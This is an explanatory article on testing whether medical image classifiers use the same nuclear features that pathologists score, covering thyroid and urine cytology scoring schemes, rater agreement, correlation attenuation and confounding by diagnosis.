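# Testing whether a medical image classifier relies on the same cell features as pathologists

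## What do pathologists score in a cell, and what would it mean for a classifier to use the same features?

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a photograph of cells under a microscope, and returns a diagnosis or the probability of one. Most are now neural networks, large formulas whose numerical settings a training procedure adjusts using many images with known diagnoses. Pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue and cells, instead check a short list of visible properties, most of them in the cell's nucleus, and for some diseases they record a grade for each one. This grade is called a feature score. For example, an irregular nuclear membrane might score 1 and a smooth one 0. A scoring scheme is a fixed list of features with rules for grading each one and usually for adding up the grades.

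Feature scores help researchers compare the features a neural network uses with those a pathologist uses. If both call a cell malignant, for example, researchers can use the scores to test whether the nuclear outline that influenced the pathologist also influenced the network's output.

### Reading a cell

Histology is the study of thin tissue slices, in which the cells keep their arrangement. Cytology is the study of loose cells, collected from urine, by scraping or with a fine needle (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, *Deep Learning for Computational Cytology*, 2022). In both, a technician stains the specimen because unstained cells are almost transparent.

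The nucleus holds the cell's DNA, and the cytoplasm is the rest of the cell around it. A pathologist looks first at the size and shape of the nucleus, checking whether it is stretched or larger than its normal neighbours, and whether nuclei crowd and overlap. The membrane around the nucleus may be smooth or irregular. It may also have grooves, which are folds along the nucleus, or pseudoinclusions, which are pockets of cytoplasm that push into the nucleus and look like bubbles inside it. Chromatin, the DNA and its packing proteins, can form coarse clumps, or it can gather at the rim and leave a pale, glassy centre, which pathologists call clearing. Nucleoli are small dense bodies inside the nucleus, and large, conspicuous ones are a warning sign in several organs. The nucleus-to-cytoplasm ratio is roughly how much of the cell the nucleus fills. Granules, small specks in the cytoplasm, matter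 mostly in blood, where they help distinguish types of white cell.

The cell features that suggest cancer differ between organs. Jiang and colleagues describe cancer cells in urine as having coarse, clumped chromatin, and thyroid cancer cells as having optically clear nuclei with grooves and inclusions. In breast samples, the warning signs are large nuclei with prominent nucleoli and the absence of myoepithelial cells, a supporting cell type. Dark, clumped chromatin therefore suggests cancer in the bladder, while pale chromatin suggests it in the thyroid. Asking whether a network "uses chromatin" is clear only if we specify the organ and whether dark or pale chromatin should indicate cancer there.

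### Two ways of scoring a thyroid nucleus

The simplest scheme comes from a thyroid tumour called noninvasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features, or NIFTP. It grows as small round follicles inside a capsule or a clear border, and its nuclei resemble those of papillary thyroid carcinoma, the main type of thyroid cancer. Pathologists used to classify it as cancer. In *Nomenclature Revision for Encapsulated Follicular Variant of Papillary Thyroid Carcinoma*, Nikiforov, Seethala and colleagues (2016) reported that all 109 patients, followed for 10 to 26 years, were alive without evidence of disease. The group removed the word "carcinoma" from the tumour's name.

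When a tumour showed no invasion, the old diagnosis depended entirely on the nuclei, and pathologists often disagreed about them. The group therefore sorted six nuclear features into three categories and scored each category 0 or 1. A later group of Asian pathologists graded eight features separately, as Jung, Bychkov and colleagues (2021) describe in *Molecular Correlates and Nuclear Features of Encapsulated Follicular-Patterned Thyroid Neoplasms*.

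| Category | Scored together, 0 or 1 per category (total 0 to 3) | Graded one by one, 0 to 3 each (total 0 to 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Size and shape | Enlargement, crowding or overlapping, elongation | Enlargement; crowding or overlapping; elongation |
| Membrane irregularity | Irregular contour, grooves, pseudoinclusions | Irregular contour; grooves; pseudoinclusions |
| Chromatin | Clearing with chromatin at the rim, glassy nuclei | Clearing |
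| No counterpart in the 0 to 3 score | | Sickle-shaped nuclei |

In the short scheme, pathologists score each category 0 if its features are absent or slight and 1 if they are present or well developed. A total of 2 or 3 supports NIFTP. Harahap, Mutmainnah and colleagues describe the scheme in *Diagnostic challenges in the assessment of thyroid neoplasms using nuclear features* and report that the World Health Organization has adopted it.

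Nikiforov and colleagues found that cut-off by having pathologists score a set of tumours without knowing the genetic results. They then compared the total scores with those results, which they used to separate NIFTP from benign overgrowth. Next, they tested the rule on 26 new cases with 22 pathologists. Its sensitivity was 98.6% and its specificity 90.1%, so it caught nearly every NIFTP and wrongly flagged about one in ten readings of benign cases. These figures are strong, but 26 cases is a small set and the calculation treats the 22 readings of each case as independent.

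For the diagnosis, a tumour needs a score of 2 or 3 and must also have a capsule or a clear border, grow mainly in follicles, show no invasion of the capsule or blood vessels, contain no dead tissue and have few dividing cells. The original rule allowed up to 1% papillae, the finger-like fronds of classic papillary carcinoma. *NIFTP*, by Jug, Poller and Jiang, notes that later criteria exclude any papillae and also certain mutations. Nikiforov and colleagues also studied 101 invasive tumours, which had the same nuclear features as the noninvasive ones and differed only in their invasion. A network could therefore separate the two groups perfectly even if its output had no relation to the nuclear score, and the lack of a relation would not be a fault in the network.

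The eight-feature version records more, scoring each feature from 0 to 3. For seven of the features, Jung and colleagues define 0 as none, 1 as under 10% of tumour cells, 2 as 10% to 50%, and 3 as over 50%. Pseudoinclusions are rarer, so the pathologist counts them over the whole slide and gives a 1 for one or two, a 2 for three to five, and a 3 for more than five.

The total has a different purpose from the short score. A cut-off of 14 separates tumours with a mutation called BRAF V600E, which is typical of papillary carcinoma, from tumours with mutations in the RAS genes or similar ones, which include NIFTP, but it does not diagnose NIFTP. The initial evidence for the cut-off was limited, because only two of the 16 tumours in the study carried BRAF V600E. Their median total was 14, against 6 for the rest. In *Differentiating BRAF V600E- and RAS-like alterations in encapsulated follicular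 patterned tumors*, Kim, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) studied the same question in 44 tumours and used a deep learning model to measure the nuclei. Nuclei in the BRAF V600E tumours were larger and much paler, which fits what pathologists mean by enlargement and clearing. However, this comparison between two groups of tumours does not show how closely a pathologist's grade for one image follows the measurement for that image.

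Comparing published totals requires care because schemes with nearly the same name use different scales. The "eight-point" scheme in the study by Harahap and colleagues drops sickle-shaped nuclei, adds a grade for how widely the features spread through the tumour, and runs from 0 to 14. A total of 14 is the maximum in that scheme but only the cut-off in Jung and colleagues' version.

### Urine cells

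For bladder cancer, pathologists use a different kind of scheme, the Paris System, which dates from 2016. It focuses on high-grade urothelial carcinoma, the dangerous form of cancer in the lining of the urinary tract. Wojcik (2025), in *The Paris system for reporting urinary cytology*, lists four features that a confident diagnosis requires: a nucleus-to-cytoplasm ratio above 0.7, moderately to severely dark nuclei, an irregular nuclear membrane and coarse chromatin. The pathologist chooses a category based on the features and the number of cells that show them, rather than adding up points.

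| Category | Ratio | Other features | Number of such cells | Risk of high-grade cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | No abnormal cells required | Benign or low-grade appearance | | 8–24% |
| Atypical | 0.5 or more | At least one of: dark nuclei, irregular membrane, coarse chromatin | | 24–53% |
| Suspicious | Above 0.7 | Dark nuclei and/or irregular membrane and coarse chromatin | Few (below 5 to 10) | 59–94% |
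| Positive | Above 0.7 | Dark nuclei, irregular membrane and coarse chromatin | Many (above 10) | 76–100% |

A cell with a low ratio does not normally qualify, however dark its nucleus. The evidence for requiring a high ratio includes a Johns Hopkins study that Wojcik recounts. Researchers took 200 urine samples in the atypical category, half from patients whose follow-up was positive, and compared several features, including nuclear size, the number of cells and the ratio. Only the ratio distinguished the samples with positive follow-up from the others.

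Wojcik, an editor of the Paris System, also describes flexibility and exceptions in its rules. The second edition puts less weight on exact numbers and prefers terms such as "few cells" and "increased ratio". Some cancers of this type have pale nuclei or a lower ratio. Degenerating cells, with broken membranes and poorly preserved chromatin, should not count towards the suspicious or positive categories. A researcher who wants feature scores from this scheme needs a grade for each of the four features, because the final category does not show which ones a cell had.

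### From expert grades to pixels

Computers used expert grades of cells long before they could analyze images well. In *Multisurface method of pattern separation for medical diagnosis applied to breast cytology*, Wolberg and Mangasarian (1990) started with 11 properties of breast cell samples, each graded from 1 (closest to benign) to 10 when the sample was collected, and found that nine differed between benign and malignant samples. *Novel Mathematical Model of Breast Cancer Diagnostics Using an Associative Pattern Classification* lists the nine: clump thickness, uniformity of cell size, uniformity of cell shape, marginal adhesion, single epithelial cell size, bare nuclei, bland chromatin, normal nucleoli and mitoses. The collection grew to 699 cases, 458 benign and 241 malignant.

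On these data a single flat plane, which amounts to a weighted sum of the nine grades and a threshold, gives an accuracy of over 97%, according to the University of Wisconsin's *Wisconsin Breast Cancer Database (WBCD)*. Nobody has to wonder what such a classifier responds to. Its only inputs are the experts' grades, and the weights are there to read. The same team began to work from digital images in 1990, as the University of Wisconsin project page records, and with pixels as the input that transparency goes. (A second Wisconsin collection, which *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* describes, has 569 samples with 30 continuous nuclear measurements. It is a separate data set and does not hold the 1 to 10 grades.)

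An image reaches the computer as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. In a convolutional neural network, which Jiang and colleagues call the most successful design for image analysis, the early layers slide small filters over the grid. A filter multiplies a patch of numbers by its weights and adds up the products, so its result is large where the patch contains a certain pattern, such as an edge. Pooling layers shrink the grid, and further layers combine simple patterns into more complex ones. The intermediate numbers are the network's activations. For a two-way diagnosis the last layer takes the final activations *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, multiplies each by a weight and adds a constant:

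*z* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

The result *z* is the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A fixed formula squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The logit is usually better than the probability for comparison with feature scores, because it still separates a clear case from a very clear one when the probability barely changes. Logits of 0, 2 and 4 give probabilities of 0.5, 0.88 and 0.98. Raising the logit from 0 to 2 adds 38 percentage points, while raising it from 4 to 6 adds less than two.

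Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, an error measure equal to −log *p* for a malignant image and −log(1 − *p*) for a benign one. The formula includes only the label and the classifier's output *p*, with no term for membranes or chromatin, so the classifier can learn to use any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss.

### Four claims about one network

The statement that a classifier "uses the same features as pathologists" can mean four different things. The weakest claim is that the network gives the same diagnosis as the pathologist. A network's output tracks a feature if the two rise and fall together across images, so that cells with irregular membranes, for example, tend to get higher logits. A network encodes a feature if the feature can be read from its activations, whether or not the last layer uses them. And a network relies on a feature if changing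 that feature alone changes the output.

An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Take 100 urine cells, half of them malignant, and suppose a network has just two final activations: *h*₁ is 1 if the nuclear membrane is irregular and 0 if it is smooth, and *h*₂ is 1 if the nucleus is dark and 0 if it is pale. Training has left it with this last layer:

*z* = 0 × *h*₁ + 4 × *h*₂ − 2

Dark nuclei get a logit of 2 and pale nuclei a logit of −2. Of the 50 dark cells, 46 are malignant, and of the 50 pale cells, 4 are, so the network's output matches the diagnosis in 92 of 100 cells. Irregular membranes and dark nuclei mostly occur together, as they do in real cancers: 43 cells have both, 43 have neither, and 14 have only one. The logit therefore tracks membrane irregularity, with a correlation of 0.72 with the experts' membrane score. The network also encodes membrane irregularity,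 since *h*₁ is 1 for every irregular membrane and 0 for every smooth one. But the network does not rely on the membrane, because redrawing an irregular membrane as smooth without changing the darkness lowers *h*₁ from 1 to 0, and the logit stays the same because the weight on *h*₁ is zero.

The definition of reliance requires changing one feature alone, which can be difficult in real cells because changing one feature can change another. For example, enlarging the nucleus while keeping the cell the same size also raises the nucleus-to-cytoplasm ratio. If the logit changes, the researcher has to either say which of the two features the test concerned or enlarge the cell in proportion, to test nuclear size with the ratio fixed.

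The invented network relies on darkness, which is one of the Paris criteria, but darkness in an image depends on the laboratory's dye as well as on the cell. Suppose a second hospital stains more heavily, so that every nucleus comes out dark, and half the cells in its samples are again malignant. The network now gives every cell a logit of 2 and calls it malignant, so its accuracy falls from 92% to 50%. Now suppose another network relies on the membrane alone, and that 45 of the 50 malignant cells at the first hospital have irregular membranes and 45 of the 50 benign ones have smooth membranes, which is compatible with the counts above. On test images from the first hospital, this network is right 90% of the time, slightly less often than the one that relies on darkness. It is still right 90% of the time at the second hospital, provided the stain leaves the outline visible.

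This question matters for safety because a hospital that buys a classifier usually sees its accuracy on test images, and accuracy on images from one source does not distinguish these two networks. It also does not show whether a classifier relies on a shortcut, a cue such as a scanner's colour cast that predicts the label in that data but has no bearing on the disease.

Pathologists have some protection against differences in staining that a network may lack. Nikiforov and colleagues point out that enlargement and elongation are easiest to judge against the normal tissue next to the tumour, and the pathologists in the study by Harahap and colleagues used adjacent benign tissue as their reference for the nuclear examination. A heavy stain darkens the adjacent tissue too, so the comparison is largely unaffected. In the standard cell-level workflow that Jiang and colleagues describe, the network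 receives small patches cut around individual cells, and these patches may contain no normal cell for comparison.

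## How reliable are the experts' scores, and how should they be collected?

Two pathologists often give the same nucleus different feature scores. This limits how strongly any classifier's output can correlate with the scores, so a researcher has to measure the disagreement before interpreting a weak correlation.

### Two measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of images to which two raters give the same grade. It can be high for an uninteresting reason. If nearly every cell in a set has clumped chromatin, two raters who answered "clumped" without looking would agree most of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

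κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of grades that match and *p*ₑ is the share that would match by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa is used for two raters and Fleiss' kappa for more than two.

Correcting for chance can greatly lower the measured agreement between experts. Wang, Hang and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Agreement for High-Grade Urothelial Cell Carcinoma in Atypical Urine Cytology*, asked 137 Taiwanese cytologists to grade the four Paris features in one cell from each of ten urine cases. Clumped chromatin was graded yes or no, and by the published counts 72% of the answers were yes. Two answers picked at random would therefore match about 60% of the time. Two participants looking at the same cell matched about 70% of the time, so the chance-corrected agreement is (0.70 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60)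 = 0.25, close to the 0.239 that Wang and colleagues report.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, treats grades as numbers and splits their variance into two parts:

ICC = variance between images / (variance between images + variance from rater error)

An ICC of 0.73 means that 73% of the variation in the grades comes from real differences between images, so the ICC is an estimate of reliability. Some versions of the ICC count one rater being consistently stricter than the others as error, while others ignore it.

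### How far pathologists agree on each feature

In *An International Interobserver Variability Reporting of the Nuclear Scoring Criteria*, Thompson, Poller and colleagues tested the 0 to 3 thyroid score on 77 general pathologists in California, Japan and the United Kingdom. The pathologists studied a 72-page training module and then scored 30 cases that 24 experts had already scored. They saw one image per case, with normal thyroid tissue for reference.

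Kappa for whether the total score fell above or below the diagnostic cut-off ranged from 0.242 to 0.930, with a mean of 0.626. According to the methods, each pathologist's scores were compared with the experts' consensus, and the experts' own scores with a consensus they had helped to form. Both comparisons give higher values than comparing two ordinary pathologists would, yet the abstract describes the results as agreement between individual observers.

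In *Interobserver and intraobserver variation in the morphological evaluation* (Liu, Bychkov and colleagues, 2019), nine Asian thyroid specialists scored digital slides of 30 noninvasive lesions with both the short scheme and the more detailed Asian one. Kappa for the nuclear score was 0.452. Agreement on chromatin was much higher, with a kappa of 0.658 to 1.000, while agreement on nuclear enlargement was only slight, which usually means a kappa of 0.20 or less.

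| Property | Thompson and colleagues: thyroid, mean kappa by region, general pathologists against experts | Liu and colleagues: thyroid, nine specialists | Wang and colleagues: urine, 137 cytologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and shape | 0.41–0.49 | Enlargement slight; elongation and overlapping fair to moderate | Nucleus-to-cytoplasm ratio 0.386 |
| Membrane | 0.60–0.65 | Fair to moderate | 0.152 |
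| Chromatin | 0.57–0.60 | 0.658–1.000 | Clumping 0.239; darkness 0.128 |

No feature is scored reliably in every study. Size is the least reliable feature in both thyroid studies, yet the nucleus-to-cytoplasm ratio is the most reliable in urine, perhaps because the Paris System gives it numerical cut-offs. Part of the low agreement in urine comes from the choice of cases. All ten cases were atypical to some degree, so the cells differed less from one another than they would in an ordinary mix, and small errors could change the grade. Researchers therefore have to estimate reliability on the images they are using rather than take it from the literature.

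Raters can also agree and still be wrong. Wang and colleagues measured the ratio of each cell with image software beforehand. One cell had a ratio of 0.39, but 80% of the participants put it between 0.5 and 0.7. A shared error like this raises kappa. If software can measure a property, the measurement is worth recording beside the grade, so that a network whose output follows the true ratio does not look wrong merely because people overestimate it.

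Raters also differ in how strictly they score. In the study by Thompson and colleagues, British pathologists gave lower thyroid scores than the other groups. In one case the experts' average total was 1.75 and the British average was 0.92, on opposite sides of the midpoint between a negative and a positive total. If one strict rater grades every image, the strictness shifts all the scores equally and leaves a correlation unchanged. If a strict rater grades half the images and a lenient rater grades the other half, the difference between them adds noise to the scores, so every rater should grade every image.

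Training seems to make scores more accurate. On the cases with genetic results, the experts' scores matched the mutation status in 85.0% of readings, compared with 75.5% for the general pathologists. Thompson and colleagues point out that the experts had spent months reviewing such features together in teleconferences. Years of practice and the number of thyroid cases seen had no significant effect.

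Scanning a slide adds another source of variation, since pathologists may learn to grade at a microscope while a network receives a digital image. In *Nuclear score evaluation in follicular-patterned thyroid lesions using optical and digital environments*, Ramos, Vale and colleagues (2022) had three pathologists score the same small area of 20 thyroid slides at a microscope and on a screen. Agreement between pathologists at the microscope (ICC) was 0.73. Agreement between microscope and screen (kappa) was 0.85, 0.69 and 0.77 for three scanning protocols, but with only 20 lesions these estimates are uncertain, and the range for the 0.69 estimate is 0.43 to 0.95. Agreement between microscope and screen may also vary by feature. The review *Lost in digitization* summarises a study in which four observers judged meningiomas, tumours of the brain's lining, both ways. Each observer's two judgements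 matched in 82% to 100% of cases for large nucleoli, but in only 71% to 80% for a high rate of cell division.

### How rater error lowers a correlation

Rater error weakens the correlation between a score and a network's output even if the network responds perfectly to the feature. The size of the effect follows from a simple model. The score is *S* = *T* + *e*, where *T* is the average grade that an unlimited number of equally skilled raters would give the image and *e* is one rater's error. Similarly, the logit is *Z* = *U* + *d*, where *d* is random variation in the output and *U* is the logit without it.

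If the errors are unrelated to each other and to *T* and *U*, they add nothing on average to the covariance, so cov(*S*, *Z*) = cov(*T*, *U*). They do add to the variances. Reliability is *R* = var(*T*) / var(*S*), which makes the standard deviation of *S* equal to that of *T* divided by √*R*. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and therefore:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*ₛ × *R*_z)

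The second reliability, *R*_z, is that of the network's logit. A trained classifier normally returns the same logit each time it receives the same image, so *R*_z is 1 if the question is about those particular images. It falls below 1 if the question is about the cell or the patient, because a second photograph or a slightly shifted crop can change the logit.

Suppose the true correlation is 0.8 and a single pathologist's grades have a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √0.5 = 0.57. Averaging the grades of several raters reduces the error, since their independent mistakes partly cancel. With *k* raters, the reliability of the average is:

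*R*ₖ = *kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*)

Averaging three raters' scores raises reliability from 0.5 to 0.75, and the observed correlation becomes 0.8 × √0.75 = 0.69. Ten raters would raise the correlation only to 0.76, so the first few extra raters help most. The average should keep its fractions, because a majority vote would give a 2-to-1 split and a unanimous grade the same score, losing information about borderline nuclei.

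Unequal reliability can also reverse the apparent importance of two features. For example, if a network's output has true correlations of 0.6 with chromatin and 0.8 with nuclear enlargement, and the experts' scores for those features have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the observed correlations will be 0.54 for chromatin and 0.36 for enlargement. Ranking the features by their observed correlations would then wrongly put chromatin first.

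Dividing an observed correlation by √*R*, where *R* is the reliability of the experts' scores, gives an estimate of the true correlation, but it also increases the sampling error and depends heavily on *R*. If the observed correlation is 0.57 and the reliability is estimated at 0.3 when it is actually 0.5, the corrected correlation is 1.04, which is impossible. The reliability must also come from the same range of images as the correlation. If rater error has a variance of 1 and the true grades have a variance of 3 over all images, the reliability is 0.75. Among malignant images alone, where the true grades might have a variance of only 1, the same raters have a reliability of 0.5.

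Most published figures are kappas, which cannot be substituted directly for *R* in the formula. *R* must be a share of variance, whereas kappa is based on how often raters choose the same category, and its value changes with the number of categories and how often raters use each one. In ordinary, unweighted kappa, a disagreement between grades 2 and 3 also counts as much as one between 0 and 3.

*Comparative performance of PD‐L1 scoring by pathologists and AI algorithms* reports both an ICC and a kappa for the same readings. Six pathologists estimated what percentage of tumour cells stained for PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors choose a treatment. On glass slides, the percentages had an ICC of 0.915, but when they were sorted into three categories, the kappa was 0.640. The highest correlation a perfect network could reach is √0.915 = 0.96 based on the ICC, but √0.640 = 0.80 based on the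 kappa. The ICC is the right figure for a study that correlates the percentages themselves.

For a yes-or-no feature with interchangeable raters, kappa and the ICC are nearly equal. Given the kappa of 0.239 for clumped chromatin in urine, a perfect network would therefore have a correlation of at most about 0.49 with one participant's answers. The same calculation does not apply to the thyroid values from Thompson and colleagues, because they compare a pathologist with a consensus. A consensus of 24 experts contains little random error, so one rater's correlation with it is roughly √*R*. A correlation of 0.6 with such a consensus would imply a reliability of about 0.36.

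### Collecting scores for a comparison

The raters should not know the diagnosis or the network's output. The formula assumes that their errors are unrelated to the output. This assumption fails if raters lean towards "irregular" in doubtful cases because they know that a cell is malignant. The network's output also follows the diagnosis, so the scores and the output would then share a correlation that is not due to the membrane or the network's response to it. Raters should not know other clinical information either. Nitta, Sugiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical-grade autonomous cytopathology through whole-slide edge tomography*, cite earlier work in which knowing a patient's human papillomavirus result could bias the reading of a cervical sample.

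The image itself can reveal the diagnosis even when the patient's file is hidden. Thompson and colleagues chose tumours without papillae so that the pathologists could not infer the nuclear grade from the tumour's architecture. Such inferences are easier to prevent with cropped cells, but a rater who grades all features of one cell in a row may still let the first grade influence the rest. Grading one feature across all images before starting the next reduces that risk.

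Raters should also see the same crop that the network receives, at the same resolution. *Assessment of individual tumor buds using keratin immunohistochemistry* describes a workable arrangement for small clusters of cancer cells, in which pathologists at seven institutions used a web platform that showed each candidate at the centre of a patch 0.25 mm wide, with a square marking the object to judge. A tight crop may make scores less reliable for features that pathologists usually judge against normal neighbouring cells, such as enlargement. A second round of grading with more tissue visible would measure how much the missing context affects the scores.

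Poor scans can slow experts' labelling, as the developers of a cervical cytology system in Tokyo found. Nitta and colleagues built the system, a scanner with a classifier, with the Cancer Institute Hospital there, and one of the developers describes the problem in *From measuring cells to making cytology more transparent*. The team scanned thousands of slides at about the quality of an ordinary pathology scanner and asked cytologists to label the cells. The work slowed dramatically at high-grade lesions, the most serious precancerous changes, because the scans were too poor for a diagnosis and the cytologists were going back to the microscope to check each cell. The developers had assumed that everyone was busy.

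Their labels therefore contained details that were missing from the network's images. This would lower the correlation in a comparison with feature scores, whether or not the network would have used those details if they had been visible. The team redesigned the scanner after a senior cytotechnologist sat with them at the microscope, pointed out individual features and asked whether they could see them on the screen.

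The images should cover the whole range of scores within each diagnostic class. If almost every malignant nucleus in the sample scores 3, the scores vary too little to show whether the logit changes with them. Wang and colleagues used their software measurements to select the ten cells across low, middle and high ratios. For a feature without such a measurement, a pathologist outside the main study can give preliminary grades to guide the selection. The final grades should not be used to select images, because extreme grades partly reflect large scoring errors. Including many extreme images also raises the correlation above what it would be in consecutive patients, so the published report should describe how the images were chosen.

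The scores should remain separate for each feature, because a thyroid total, like a Paris category, does not show which features produced it.

Finally, the images should come from patients with no images in the training set. A network can memorise the labels of its training images, and its logits for them may then reflect the memorised diagnosis more than anything visible in the cell. The data should be split by patient rather than by image, because cells from one patient share a stain, a scanner and often a tumour.

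### How many images are enough?

The number depends on the smallest correlation that the study should be able to detect. For a correlation *r*, a standard approximation is:

*n* = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / (½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))))²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, or an 80% chance of detecting the correlation if it exists. Detecting a correlation of *r* = 0.3 requires 85 independent images. Analyzing benign and malignant cells separately requires 85 for each class.

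This *r* is the correlation after rater error has weakened it. If the true correlation is 0.3 and the scores have a reliability of 0.5, the study has to detect a correlation of 0.21, which takes about 172 images. Averaging three raters' scores raises that correlation to 0.26 and reduces the number of images to about 114. Testing several features requires more images. For the eight features of the Asian thyroid scheme, dividing the 5% significance level by eight to guard against chance findings raises the original 85 images to about 137.

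The word "independent" is the harder condition. Cells from one patient resemble each other, so the twentieth cell adds less than the first. With *m* cells per patient, the variance of the estimated correlation grows by a factor of roughly:

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρₛ × ρ_z

Here ρₛ is the within-patient correlation of the scores, which is high if cells from the same patient tend to get similar grades, and ρ_z is the same quantity for the logits. With 1,000 cells from 50 patients (20 each) and both correlations at 0.5, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.25 = 5.75, so the cells are equivalent to about 174 independent ones. If both correlations are 0.8, which is plausible when each slide has its own stain, the factor is 13.2 and the cells are equivalent to only 76 independent ones, fewer than the 85 needed.

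Adding patients helps far more than adding cells. If the 1,000 cells come from 200 patients instead of 50, with the same within-patient correlations of 0.8, the factor is 3.6 and the sample is equivalent to about 280 independent cells, for the same amount of grading. Having three raters grade each cell makes the scores more reliable but doesn't add cells or patients.

### Data sets that already have scores

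Collecting grades is expensive, but a few public data sets of blood cells already include them. *WBCAtt* (Tsutsui, Pang and Wen, 2023) contains labels for 11 attributes, including cell size, nucleus shape, chromatin density and granule colour, in each of 10,298 white blood cells from healthy people. No agreed list of attributes existed, so the team drew one up from the medical literature and discussions with pathologists. Different annotators later relabelled 1,000 of the images and matched 96.1% of the original labels. *WBCAtt+* (Tsutsui, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa for each attribute, ranging from 0.79 for cell size to above 0.99 for the presence of granules.

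These figures are much higher than those for cancer cells, but the labelling was not blind. Biomedical students did most of it, and the name of the cell type appeared with each image. Tsutsui and colleagues describe this as a compromise to avoid paying pathologists, and explain that a student who sees the name "lymphocyte" could use the fact that a healthy one should not have a nucleus with several lobes. Two students with the same hint will agree more often, so the kappas probably overstate how reliably people can see the attributes. The hint also ties the attribute labels to the cell type that a classifier learns to predict.

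The attributes also vary little within some cell types. In the 2026 analysis, a high nucleus-to-cytoplasm ratio correlates at 0.91 with being a lymphocyte, which leaves few low-ratio lymphocytes for a within-class comparison. WBCAtt is a good source of images, but a researcher testing a cell-type classifier would do well to have a blinded pathologist regrade a sample of them.

For diseased cells, *HemBLIP* (2026) uses LeukemiaAttri, which it describes as about 10,000 labelled cells from five types of leukaemia, with seven attributes defined by experts. The *HemBLIP* team removed incomplete and erroneous entries before using it. Some larger datasets may not contain human grades. *AttriGen* (2025) presents a network, trained on WBCAtt, that labels the attributes of new images with a reported accuracy of 94.62%. Correlating a classifier's output with such labels compares two networks, which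 may share mistakes.

### Features that experts use but nobody asked them to score

Even perfectly reliable scores cover only the features on the list. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not record large nucleoli, cell size or variation in nuclear size, any of which could have influenced the participants' diagnoses. The thyroid schemes also have gaps. Liu and colleagues found that neither could reliably separate NIFTP from similar-looking cancers that had a BRAF V600E mutation or had spread slightly to the lymph nodes.

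The Tokyo project ran into this problem twice after it fixed its scanner. The classifier did well on internal tests but poorly on real specimens, where even a tiny error rate among hundreds of thousands of cells produced enough false alarms to hide the few abnormal cells. The developers noticed that the same kinds of cell kept causing the errors and showed them to their clinical partners. The cytologists routinely recognised distinct types, such as parabasal and metaplastic cells, among those the developers had labelled simply "negative", but no one had asked them to label these types. Teaching the classifier the different types improved its performance substantially, according to the developer.

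The second gap appeared when the team tested the system at four centres and it performed noticeably worse at one of them. The classifier kept mistaking cells with yellowish cytoplasm for low-grade lesions. Experts immediately identified them as navicular cells, which are harmless, full of glycogen and more common in younger women. This centre screened a younger population. Nitta and colleagues added navicular cells as an eleventh class, with 267 training examples. Performance improved modestly overall and most clearly at that centre. The new class may not explain all of the improvement, because the retraining also added images of other cell types from 14 of the centre's slides.

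A list of features can have the same kind of gap as these cell-type labels. For example, none of the nuclear schemes for thyroid or urine includes yellow cytoplasm. If a list omits a property that experts use, a network may respond to that property too and still correlate only weakly with every score.

The project found its gaps by showing experts the classifier's repeated errors. A researcher can look for them earlier by checking how well a pathologist's feature grades predict their diagnoses, then asking the pathologist about the images where the predictions are wrong. It also helps to ask pathologists directly which features they find useful. In *Histological interpretation of differentiated vulvar intraepithelial neoplasia (dVIN) remains challenging*, a study of a precancerous condition of the vulva, pathologists recorded whether each of 15 features was present and, if so, whether it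 was useful or very useful for the diagnosis.

Pathologists' answers about what they relied on may be wrong, because people do not always know what influenced them. Testing what a pathologist relies on would require changing one feature while keeping the others fixed, as it would for a network.

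## When does correlating expert scores with the classifier's output tell us anything?

A researcher who has a feature score and a logit for every image can calculate the correlation between them, but the result is easy to misread. The logit can correlate strongly with the scores for a feature the network ignores, or have a correlation near zero with the scores for the only feature it relies on.

### High correlations without reliance

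Suppose pathologists grade chromatin from 0 to 8 in equal numbers of benign and malignant cells. The mean grade is 2 for benign cells and 6 for malignant cells, with a standard deviation (SD) of 1.5 in each class. A classifier's mean logit is −3 for benign cells and +3 for malignant cells, with an SD of 1 in each class. The classifier responds only to stain colour, which differs between the classes because the malignant samples came from a laboratory that used a redder dye. Within each class, stain colour is unrelated to chromatin grade.

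The pooled correlation, over all cells together, is high anyway. Each class mean lies 2 points from the overall mean score and 3 points from the overall mean logit, so the covariance is 2 × 3 = 6. The variance of the scores is 1.5² + 2² = 6.25 and the variance of the logits is 1² + 3² = 10. Therefore:

pooled correlation = 6 / √(6.25 × 10) = 0.76

Among cells that share a diagnosis, the correlation is 0. The overall correlation of 0.76 arises entirely because the expert scores and the logits both differ between benign and malignant cells, which the classifier's accuracy had already shown.

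The pooled correlation between the chromatin score and the logit would be clearly positive whatever their relationship within each class. If they were perfectly correlated within each class, the pooled correlation would be 0.95. If they were perfectly negatively correlated, so that worse chromatin always meant a lower logit within a class, it would still be 0.57. The problem gets worse as classifiers improve, because a wider gap between the classes' mean logits leaves a smaller share of the logit's variance within the classes.

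Reimers, Runge and Denzler showed this in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, using a network whose workings they could inspect. It had a single filter, 3 by 2 pixels, and learned to tell pictures of a box from pictures of a cross. Seven small patterns occur in every box and in no cross. The filter could fit only one of them, yet each of the seven explained more than 97.5% of the variance in the output. When the researchers held the class fixed, only the pattern in the filter was still significantly related to the output.

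In *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, Spisak (2022) makes the same argument about variables such as age or head movement in brain scans. The outputs of a model that doesn't use such a variable can still correlate with it, because the outputs and the variable are both related to the diagnosis. It is therefore more informative to test for the correlation among images with the same diagnosis.

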